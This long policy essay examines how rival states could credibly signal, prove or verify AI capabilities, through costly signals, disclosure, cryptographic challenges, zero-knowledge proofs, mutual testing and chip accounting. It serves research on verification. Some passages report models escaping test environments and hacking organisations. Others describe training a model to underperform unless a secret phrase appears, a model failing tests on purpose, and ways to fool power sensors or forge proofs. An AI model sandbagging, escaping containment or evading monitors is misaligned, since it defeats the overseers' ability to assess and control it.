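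A weak state that reports its capabilities honestly may still refuse the limit, as China could if it were truly behind and the rule would keep it there. Yoder sees this as a general obstacle to reassurance, his term for convincing others that a state's goals are compatible with theirs. Cutting forces or giving up an efficient weapon leaves even a peaceful state more vulnerable to third countries, so peaceful states hesitate to do it, which makes them hard to tell apart from hostile ones. A state that wants to look tough can often do so more easily, by making a public threat that it fully intends to carry out and that hurts it only if it backs down.

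Restraint can also have several explanations. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026). The order lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 had been public for three days when it went offline. Disrupting a leading American company suggests that officials took the model's abilities seriously, and they may not have meant the order as a message to anyone. But Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, reported that the trigger was apparently concern about jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably have concluded that the model was unusually dangerous, that its safeguards were unusually bad, or that US officials had panicked.

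### Admissions against interest

A government that reports its own serious incident, such as a model escaping from a test environment, faces embarrassment, lost customers and demands for inspections. A rival can ask how likely the government would be to report the incident if it hadn't happened.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that such an escape happened in the past year. A government that had an escape would admit it 30% of the time, and one that hadn't would invent an escape 1% of the time. After an admission, the rival should put the chance that it is true at

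$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 77\%.$$

A government that is behind and wants to seem more advanced might boast about an escape. If the rival thinks such a government would invent one 5% of the time, the figure falls to 40%. The same report is therefore more convincing from a state that has been trying to look harmless.

An admission is better evidence of honesty if the rival would probably never have found out otherwise. By one account, Iraqi officials after 1991 admitted only what they thought foreigners already knew, which did them little harm but also earned little trust. Even an admission the rival didn't expect confirms only the incident it describes. A government could confess to a minor escape so that its denial of a much worse one sounded honest. This would be riskier if the confession had to include technical records, because the rival's experts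 might use them to find the model the government was hiding.

A government that wants to keep hearing about its rival's accidents has to resist exploiting the ones it hears about. If Washington answered a Chinese report of an escaped model with new sanctions, China's loss from reporting honestly might rise from 2 in the original example to 4.5. This is more than the 4 that China would gain from being believed, so China would keep quiet the next time.

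### When the sender changes after the signal

Patell and Guest raise two difficulties for any promise of restraint, one of which they call the power shift problem. A penalty that would hurt the United States today could seem trivial once AI had made the country much richer and stronger. If it had deposited money with a third country, it might no longer need the money, or might take it back by force. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest depositing something that AI wouldn't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

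The other difficulty is the type shift problem, which is that the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Let $p$ be the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive by the time it has overwhelming power, $W$ what a preventive war would cost the rival, and $D$ what domination would cost it. Even if the rival is certain that today's government is restrained, it stays at peace only if

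$$p \le \frac{W}{D}.$$

If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated, it can tolerate a 10% chance that the government turns aggressive. A 15% chance that the next president will be more aggressive would be enough to make it attack.

These problems do much less damage to a signal of strength. A state that proved in March that its model could hack well will normally still have that ability in September, even under a new president, so the rival can treat that ability as a minimum. Yoder finds a similar pattern with rising powers, whose threats become more credible and friendly gestures less credible as they grow.

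A signal of weakness, in contrast, goes out of date. If a weak state has a 5% chance of a breakthrough each month, the chance that it is still weak after a year is $0.95^{12}$, or about 54%. It would have to keep renewing the signal, and installment costs suit this well. Each month that a state keeps to a limit on training, it gives up any progress it could have made without the limit. The state might eventually abandon the limit, as Quek warns can happen with installment costs in general, but a rival that saw this would learn something from it too.

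New leaders can change how honestly a government reports, for better or worse. Gorbachev's officials kept denying the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Yeltsin admitted it soon after he replaced them. The power shift problem is a more serious one for penalties. A government hiding a model that it expects to win the race won't care much about a tariff or losing a deposit of chips. Penalties should therefore deter lies about modest advantages better than lies about decisive ones, which rivals most need to detect.

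Promises of restraint can also reveal capabilities by accident. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by tightening congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but they note that this might reveal that such weapons were coming. A government that wants to look both restrained and weak may therefore find that evidence of its restraint makes it look less weak.

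### How people read costly signals

The theory assumes that the receiver notices the cost and draws the right conclusion. Quek tested this in 2017 with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat's cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

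| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it by carrying out the threat. For the other three kinds of cost, a low cost was no better than none, and for installment costs even a high one wasn't clearly better than none. The participants were members of the public judging an imaginary threat, but if governments react the same way, token gestures would do little to make a capability report believable.

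Politicians seem to respond to costly actions too. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports an experiment in which sunk costs and tied hands both affected how determined decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, judged a state to be.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on more than 30,000 documents to examine how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. It found that leaders sometimes ignored costly actions and trusted their impressions of the people they had met. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that Hitler seemed to be a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of Chamberlain's ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence.

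Prior beliefs also made costly actions less convincing. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still believed that the Soviet Union was expansionist even after it took costly steps to reassure the West. Reagan changed his mind, partly because of his private meetings with Gorbachev. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) finds that people more generally accept signals that fit their beliefs and dismiss those that don't. One American official might therefore see a Chinese limit on training as proof of weakness, while another might see it as a trick.

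Actions still seem to count for more than words. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when Khrushchev was exaggerating his missile force. They found that events shaped American leaders' perceptions more than any diplomatic message did. Private messages were also more precise than public statements, although the sender supposedly risks nothing by sending them.

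Most of this evidence concerns intentions, and intelligence agencies may read signals about capability more carefully than leaders do. Yarhi-Milo found that British and American agencies concentrated on counting weapons, and even inferred intentions from the totals. Today's agencies would probably pay close attention to an action that changed how many chips a rival was using. But a president who has met the rival leader in person, as Trump has met Xi, might not accept their view. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled that when he briefed the president he had to allow for Carter having met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, when he himself hadn't.

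## Can a state prove a capability, or its absence, without giving it away?

A government doesn't need a reputation for honesty if it has hard evidence, meaning proof that its rival can check without trusting it. It only has to decide whether to show that evidence. If it doesn't, the rival can still learn something by asking why a government that could have proved its strength chose not to.

### What silence gives away

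In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately analyzed a seller who can stay silent about a product but can't lie about it, because the buyer can check any claim.

Suppose a government's best model can complete 20%, 50% or 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and its rival thinks the three are equally likely. The government knows the figure, wants to look strong and can prove the figure without effort or risk. The rival knows all of this except the figure itself.

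| Governments that show their result | What silence could mean | Rival's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20%, 50% or 80% | 50% |
| Those with 80% | 20% or 50% | 35% |
| Those with 80% or 50% | 20% | 20% |

If every government kept quiet, the rival would estimate 50%, the average of the three possible scores, so a government with 80% does better to show its result. Silence then means 20% or 50%, and the rival lowers its estimate to 35%. Now a government with 50% also does better to show its result. Only a government with 20% has no reason to show its result, so the rival can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unraveling, and it works the same way with a hundred possible scores as with three. If no proof were required, the weakest government could claim 80%, but here it would have to prove it.

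Whether a government shows its evidence depends heavily on how much doing so would help the rival. Suppose that proving the result helps the rival defend itself, and that this harms the government as much as looking 20 points weaker. A government with 80% still shows its result, because a net 60 is better than what it would get by staying quiet. A government with 50% would net only 30, so it stays quiet and lets the rival estimate 35%. If the harm were 50 points, all three governments could stay quiet and the rival would learn nothing. A way of proving a capability without revealing the method therefore helps governments that want to speak and makes silence look worse for the others.

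### Having nothing to show

Unraveling also requires the rival to know that the government has evidence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye studied company managers who may or may not have learned something, when investors can't tell which. Let $u$ be the chance that the government in the example has no result to show. Governments with 50% or 80% still show theirs if they can. The silent ones are those with no result, whose models average 50%, and those hiding a 20%, so the rival's estimate after silence is

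$$\frac{50u + 20(1-u)/3}{u + (1-u)/3}.$$

The estimate is 27.5% if $u$ is 10% and 42.5% if $u$ is 50%. At 50%, the weakest government looks more than twice as capable as it is.

This exception fits AI well. A government may not know what a new model can do, because the developer hasn't reported a result or because nobody has tested, for example, whether the model can copy itself to another machine. A government's claim not to know is therefore hard to disprove. Two governments could remove this excuse by agreeing to run a particular test on every new frontier model by a fixed date, after which failing to report a result would count against them.

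Unraveling can fail when governments want to look weak, because a strong government can also produce a genuine test result of 20%, by hurrying the test or using an old model. If weak governments could prove their weakness, one with 20% would do so first, then one with 50%, and the rival would infer that a silent government had 80%. Instead, all three could show the same 20%, leaving the rival with its original estimate of 50%. Unraveling works only if the governments that want to stand out have evidence that the others can't produce.

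Observers already draw conclusions from silence about AI. In October, Birch (2026) noticed in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that a list of 376 mathematical papers from OpenAI included none on cryptography. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, says in *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"* that a blackout in academic publications on code-breaking "would be a tell-tale sign". Six weeks after Birch's remark, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography. The gap in the list is consistent with concealment, but also with researchers not having finished checking their work or having started with other problems.

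### Letting the rival set the problem

Some problems are very hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. Suppose Washington claims that an American model has broken a digital signature scheme, which lets people prove that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Beijing could generate a new pair of keys, keep the secret one, and send Washington the public one with a message to sign by a deadline. If Washington returns a valid signature in time, it has either broken the scheme or stolen the key. If the attack works by recovering the secret key, the signature looks like any other and reveals nothing about the method.

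Beijing should set the problem, because Washington could easily "break" a key it had made itself. Using a series of problems also makes a lucky pass unlikely. A weaker method that works on one key in ten would pass three independent challenges only once in a thousand tries.

A real attack shows which claims suit this treatment. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described researchers using Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Birch reports that, for the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key by a factor of 67 million, from about $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$. This reduced the job to a few hours on one server. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that such an attack is extremely easy to verify, since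 you can send people the code and let them run it. In a challenge, the attacker could keep the code secret and send only the signatures.

Anthropic's researchers also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Green says subtle speed-ups like this are harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. The proof would also reveal how the attack works.

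Challenges work less well for hacking than for code-breaking, because the rival that builds the target network can record every command the model sends and see how it got in. A challenge also doesn't show that an AI did the work, since a government could put its best human experts on the problem. Setting hundreds of fresh problems with an hour to solve them would make human work implausible, but would also reveal how fast the model is.

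### Sealing a result and opening it later

A government may want credit for a result that it can't safely show yet. It can use a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Nobody should be able to work out the file from its fingerprint, or find a second file with the same one. The government writes its result in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the fingerprint with a date. A year later it releases the file and the random number, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. Without the random number, a rival might be able to guess the result early. If the file contained only a whole-number score between 0 and 100, the rival could compute all 101 fingerprints and see which one matched.

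A government can publish a cryptographic commitment to a file about its AI capabilities without revealing the contents. When the government later opens the file, its rival can verify that the file existed on the date of the commitment and hasn't changed since. The contents could still be false, so the file would need to include something the rival can test at that point, such as a working attack on software that everyone has since repaired.

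A dishonest government could also seal contradictory files in March, one describing its model as dangerous and another describing it as harmless, and open only the one that suits it in September. To prevent this, the two governments could agree to each number their sealed files and open all of them by a fixed date. A government that had sealed a test result in March would also lose Dye's excuse, because opening the file would prove it had known the result since then.

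### Proving that a secret works

With a zero-knowledge proof, a government can convince its rival that it has something with certain properties without showing what it is. In *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Bischoff explains that the two sides exchange messages over many rounds, and the rival becomes more confident with each one. If a cheating government has an even chance of passing each round, it will pass 20 in a row about once in a million attempts. Modern versions replace the exchange with a single file that anyone can check.

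In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to warn people about a code-breaking method without publishing its circuit, the list of operations a quantum computer would carry out. Google researcher Craig Gidney had found a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that the attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

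Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes the steps. Google wrote an ordinary computer program that runs a circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stops with an error if any answer is wrong, and counts the circuit's qubits and operations. Google then ran this program on the secret circuit inside special software that produces a proof that the program finished, along with upper limits on the counts. Anyone can check the proof against the public program without seeing the circuit. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all 9,024 tests only about once in 8,000 tries.

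The proof covers one step of the attack, which the full attack repeats many times. Outsiders still have to judge, in the usual way, the reasoning used to estimate the total computing resources needed from that one step. The proof also does not show when anyone will build the machine.

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's checking program and used them to forge a proof of an impossible result that still passed verification.

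| Upper limit in the proof | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates (the expensive operations) | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

Ryan gave some operations invalid codes, so that the program carried them out but didn't count them. He also had operations write over their own inputs, which a quantum computer can't do. The forgery was indistinguishable from a proof of a real improvement. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims stand. Ryan published his findings, but a government that discovered such a bug could keep it secret and use it to forge proofs of false claims. A rival would want to examine the checking program carefully before accepting any proof, particularly from a state that says its AI is good at finding bugs.

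The secret lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, combined ideas from the Google team's earlier papers and published similarly efficient circuits on 1 June. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, congratulated him and listed what a zero-knowledge proof gives away. It draws attention to the problem, other researchers learn from it that a solution exists, and spies and thugs learn who has it. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, had urged other teams to follow Google's example, but Gidney now thinks researchers should publish openly.

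Similar proofs may soon cover the AI itself. FlashProve, a prototype in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. A government could use this to show that its model had solved a rival's challenge without human help. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as the response. At that rate, a test that normally costs \$10,000 would cost up to \$950,000, which is too much for daily use but affordable for a government making an important claim.

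### Showing it to someone else

The low-tech alternative is for the state to show everything to a third party, which checks the claim and announces only whether it is true. The rival can rely on that verdict if it trusts the third party's honesty and skill. But the third party learns the whole method and could leak it.

The best third party to confirm a claim is one that would prefer it to be false. HAWK's designers had spent years on their scheme and had good reason to look for a mistake in Anthropic's attack, but Birch reports that they confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from the competition to become an American standard. A Chinese observer could learn more from that withdrawal than from an American agency's endorsement. However, governments usually share secrets that matter to national security with their allies, not with parties that would prefer the claim to be false.

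### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

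Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had vouched for the finding on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was "new" and "valid". He said it concerned algorithms in current use but wouldn't name them. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse's statement is a second opinion if British cryptographers repeated the work, but it adds much less if they relied on the NSA's analysis.

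A sceptical official in Beijing could still reasonably conclude that the companies had found something. A bluff would have required two competing companies, several American agencies and a British one to risk their credibility on a claim that other cryptographers may soon be able to test. The companies had also planned to replace their own encryption several years later, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. The earlier switch is expensive, but it is only modest evidence of a discovery, because the threat of quantum computers was already a reason to switch.

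The official would have much more trouble judging how serious the weaknesses were. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two American statements from 2 December. In its own statement, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in its joint statement with the other two bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't reconcile the two. A report by the news site Axios may explain the difference. According to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), Axios reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The amount needed could be anything from a month's use of one data centre to more chips than anyone owns.

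Beijing also couldn't tell how much of the work the models had done, since the statement credits researchers who were testing the models, or whether the work was continuing. Constantin says the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it, but that it is unclear whether all of them did.

Anthropic had handled another discovery differently that same week. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One described a theoretical attack on those standards. Because Anthropic had published the method, outside cryptographers could assess the attack for themselves. By the next day they were saying that it posed no practical threat, because it would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin,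 2026).

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how bad the threat from the secret discoveries was, while Bitcoin fell more than 25% in the four days to 5 December. Google's researchers had worried in March that unsubstantiated claims about broken cryptography could do this kind of damage, which is partly why they published a proof.

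Although the December announcement contained no technical details, it revealed to code-breakers everywhere that the weaknesses exist and that AI can help find them. The companies said that the newer standards rest on different mathematics and are unaffected, which gives code-breakers reason to look at the older algorithms those standards are meant to replace. Chinese researchers have the tools to try. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by universities in Finland and China that credits Chinese models with helping to find 63 flaws in technologies designed to withstand future computers. Gidney's point about spies also applies, because American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work.

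Washington could have given Beijing much better evidence. If it had a complete break, it could have solved a challenge set by Beijing. If its attack still needed too much computing power, it could have solved a challenge with a shorter key or published a zero-knowledge proof like Google's. But the announcement was meant to get Americans and their allies to change their encryption, and they already had the NSA's word. If American spies can use the weaknesses, convincing Beijing would only make China replace its own encryption sooner.

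### Why failing a test proves so little

All of these methods prove that a government can do something. They don't work for proving that it can't, because a model is capable of a task if even one way of using it succeeds. Let $s(e)$ be the model's score when testers use a particular set of tools, prompts, training and computing time, written $e$. Its capability is the best score that any such set could produce:

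$$c = \max_e s(e).$$

If a model scores 40% on a test without cheating or getting lucky, its capability on that test is at least 40%. To show that its capability is at most 40%, testers would have to try every possible way of eliciting it, including with tools that nobody has invented yet.

Repeating a test provides only limited evidence that a capability is absent. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row, so after 300 failures a rival could be fairly confident that the success rate with that setup was below 1%. But an attacker who can try many more times than the testers did may still succeed. The calculation also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. A government that wanted to look weak could train the model to fail unless the prompt contained a secret phrase.

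The rival could avoid most of these tricks by testing the model itself, with its own tools and for as long as it liked. But to be sure nobody was interfering, it would want the weights on its own computers, which would require the government to give the model away.

Even a perfect test of one model gives no information about a government's other models. FlashProve can show that a particular model gave the answers, but not that the government has no better one. Similarly, Anthropic's lattice papers let cryptographers judge the published attack, but not whether the company had found a stronger one.

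A government that has weak AI and fears sabotage therefore can't protect itself by failing tests, no matter how many it honestly fails. It would have to show that it lacks something a stronger model needs, such as enough chips to train one, and its rival would have to inspect much more than the model to verify this.

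## How could a rival corroborate or verify a report?

A rival can corroborate a report by finding support for it from a source that the reporting state does not control, such as a spy, a satellite or a laboratory in a third country. Verification is a check that one government makes on the other's report under procedures both have agreed to. The United States and China already try to corroborate what they hear about each other's AI, but they have not announced any agreement on verification.

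### What a second source adds

In a hypothetical case, Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that China has a secret model that can break into well-defended power grids, and Beijing denies it. A government without such a model would always deny having one, and Washington expects a government with one to deny it 90% of the time. In 1,000 cases like this, 300 governments would have the model and 270 of them would deny it, along with all 700 of the others. The denial therefore lowers Washington's estimate only to 270 in 970, or about 28%.

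Suppose Washington also has an independent source, perhaps an agent at a Chinese developer. The source has a 60% chance of finding out about the model if it exists, and a 5% chance of mistakenly reporting it if it doesn't.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Has the model | Lacks it | Chance that China has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the denial | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| After the denial | 270 | 700 | 28% |
| Denial, and the source finds nothing | 108 | 665 | 14% |
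| Denial, but the source reports the model | 162 | 35 | 82% |

The source's finding changes Washington's estimate far more than the denial does. If a second source of the same quality also found nothing, the chance would fall to about 6%, but only if the two sources' errors were independent. If the second source was only repeating what it heard from the first, the chance would stay at 14%.

The reporting state can weaken a source by hiding things better. If China became so secretive that the source would find a real model only 10% of the time, finding nothing would leave the estimate at 27%. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how American agencies faced this problem with Iraq. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. For years afterwards it also hid most of its biological weapons programme, which outsiders discovered only because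 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. In 1997, 1999 and 2002 the agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, although it had suspended the programmes by then. They had almost no direct evidence, but this did not reassure them because they expected Iraq to hide its work well.

### Insiders and victims

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cover six ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people. They think governments could set up whistleblower programmes with little preparation, interview staff, or use their intelligence agencies. None of this needs new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state determined to hide something.

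A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose each of them has a 0.2% chance of revealing it in a given year. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one talks within the year is about 10%, and if 500 know, it is about 63%. But a government can divide the work so that few people understand all of it. The Soviet biological weapons programme did this, and more than a decade passed before a senior insider defected. Insiders can also be wrong. An engineer who reports a frightening model may have believed a colleague's exaggeration, and a rival might worry that the government had sent him to mislead it.

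An organisation attacked by an escaped model can give its own account of the incident. Hugging Face published a timeline after OpenAI's escaped models hacked it in July 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* says that Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations that month, and that models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot have also acted outside the limits of their tests. A victim in a third country can confirm such an incident even if the developer and its government say nothing. However, the victim may not know which model attacked it, and there is no victim to report anything if a model stays inside its test environment.

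### Open models and closed ones

The simplest way to check a report about a released model is to test the model, but Washington can do this much more easily than Beijing. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models, so CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro without asking permission. A tester with the weights can remove the safeguards, train the model further and let it try a task thousands of times, all without the developer seeing the questions.

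The leading American companies mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights private. A Chinese tester who managed to buy access would have to work with the safeguards on and send every question to the company, which could change the model during the test.

In the power-grid example, suppose American testers would find a hacking ability in an open Chinese model 90% of the time, while Chinese testers would find it in a closed American one only 40% of the time. After the same denial and a test that found nothing, Washington's estimate of the chance that the other side's model has the ability would fall to about 4%, and Beijing's only to about 20%. An honest American denial would therefore be harder to believe than an honest Chinese one, and the United States would have to offer something more, such as supervised access, to be believed equally. China might reasonably ask for such access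 in return for continuing to publish its weights. If Chinese developers keep their best models private, as some seem to be starting to do, checking will become more equal because both sides will know less.

Washington cannot use published weights to learn about a model that a Chinese laboratory has kept back. Beijing may find it easier to learn about secret American projects, because journalists can report on companies more freely in the United States than in China, and staff can more easily speak to the press.

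Testers in a third country might help both sides verify each other's reports. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes joint tests by the American and British AI safety institutes. An international network of such institutes has also run a pilot exercise, using testing software developed by two of its members. Beijing has reasons to distrust a British confirmation of an American result, so a country on good terms with both Beijing and Washington, perhaps Singapore, might be a better choice to check the results. But an institute can test a closed model only as thoroughly as the developer allows, and one that borrows the Americans' test questions and tools will probably repeat their mistakes.

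### Testing each other's models

Two governments could also agree to test each other's models before release. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear explosions in 1988. Scientists from each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site to find out whether their instruments could check a limit on the size of explosions. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping later arms control.

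Visiting scientists can measure the size of a nuclear explosion with a sensor in the ground, without seeing the bomb, but an AI tester needs to spend days or weeks with the model. The tester would see the model's answers, which could help train a rival model, and might find weaknesses to exploit later. If the developer could watch the tests, it would learn what the other government was worried about. The questions can also be dangerous, because a government may have to draw on its own secrets about biological or nuclear weapons to test whether a model could help build them.

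For these reasons, Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, and they think research into verification methods is safer. A technique for proving how much computing power a developer used probably won't make anyone's model better, and engineers can often design it to confirm only facts that both sides already know. But someone could build a flaw into a shared method and later use it to fake compliance, so they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find bugs.

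Special hardware could remove some of the risks of testing each other's models. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner while the chip works on it, and can produce a signed record of which program ran. An American developer could load an encrypted model onto such a machine, and Chinese testers could load encrypted questions. The machine would run the test, release only the score and erase the rest. Neither side would see what the other had loaded, and both could check that neither had changed the program.

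Both governments would have to trust the hardware used to check a report, and Beijing has reasons to suspect a hidden back door in an American-designed chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with chip-based checks. One alternative they discuss is a small computing cluster that both sides can physically guard. Another survey, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), has a section on proving that test results are authentic.

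A tester who sees only the score will also struggle to get the model's best performance, because testers normally do this by reading what the model tried, working out why it failed and giving it better tools. The two sides could agree to release a few randomly chosen transcripts, but this would reveal more about the model. Even if a low score is authentic, the model could have failed on purpose, or the developer could have submitted its second-best model.

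### Counting the chips

A failed test can't show that a government has no better model, so a rival may want to check whether that government has enough chips to have trained one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gathers evidence on how many chips outsiders can find. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI had identified data centres holding 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

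Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment.

| Computing power, in H100 chips | Electricity | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of that size |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since it all fits in a 12-metre container |

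In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. A constant 10-megawatt load stands out in a power company's electricity records, but it could come from a smelter, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. These findings assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

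That is enough for serious work. If each of 10,000 chips performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, then in 100 days they perform

$$10^4 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (8.64 \times 10^6) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$. The largest developers train on a bigger scale, so a cluster of this size probably couldn't produce a leading model from scratch by known methods. But it could adapt a model that someone had trained elsewhere, or run many copies of it.

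A rival could use a full count of a state's chips to estimate an upper limit on the capability of any model the state could plausibly have trained, but the count wouldn't show which models it actually trained. That limit rises over time as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computing power.

### Checking what the chips did

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to check training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep enough records to prove how they had produced it. Inspectors would track chips from the factory to prevent anyone from building up a secret stock. Later proposals, which Koopmanschap and Barten compare, still rely on tracking chips and on rerunning parts of the declared work.

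A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Its operator might declare that it used 60 million to serve customers and 9 million to train a new model, and that the other 3 million were idle. Inspectors would pick random pieces of the declared training, rerun them on computers they trust, and compare the results. If the operator had falsified 5% of the training record, 60 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. Inspectors would then use power sensors to check whether the chips declared idle were really idle.

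Those 3 million hours are only 4% of the total, but DeepSeek reported using fewer for the final training run of its V3 model. Ruling out a hidden project of that size requires very accurate accounting of computing power. This accounting is hard because rerunning the same work can give slightly different results even when everyone is honest, and an operator might design code to pass the spot checks.

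Researchers have begun to test some parts of a verification system. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip running a small model. The sensor recorded the permitted work as a baseline, then detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with that work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on all the chips in a data centre of 100,000 would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings. An operator could also defeat the sensor by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the baseline, because the baseline would then include training.

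*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at the point where it connects to the outside world. Inspectors would take a dated fingerprint of everything that went in or out, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprint. This avoids putting a device on every chip, but it doesn't show whether the declared work was harmless.

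The table compares how ready the various methods are.

| Method | What it could check | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Almost any report | In use, with unknown reliability |
| Testing released models | What those models can do | In use, and much easier with open weights |
| Satellite images | Whether a large data centre exists | In use, weak below about 10 megawatts |
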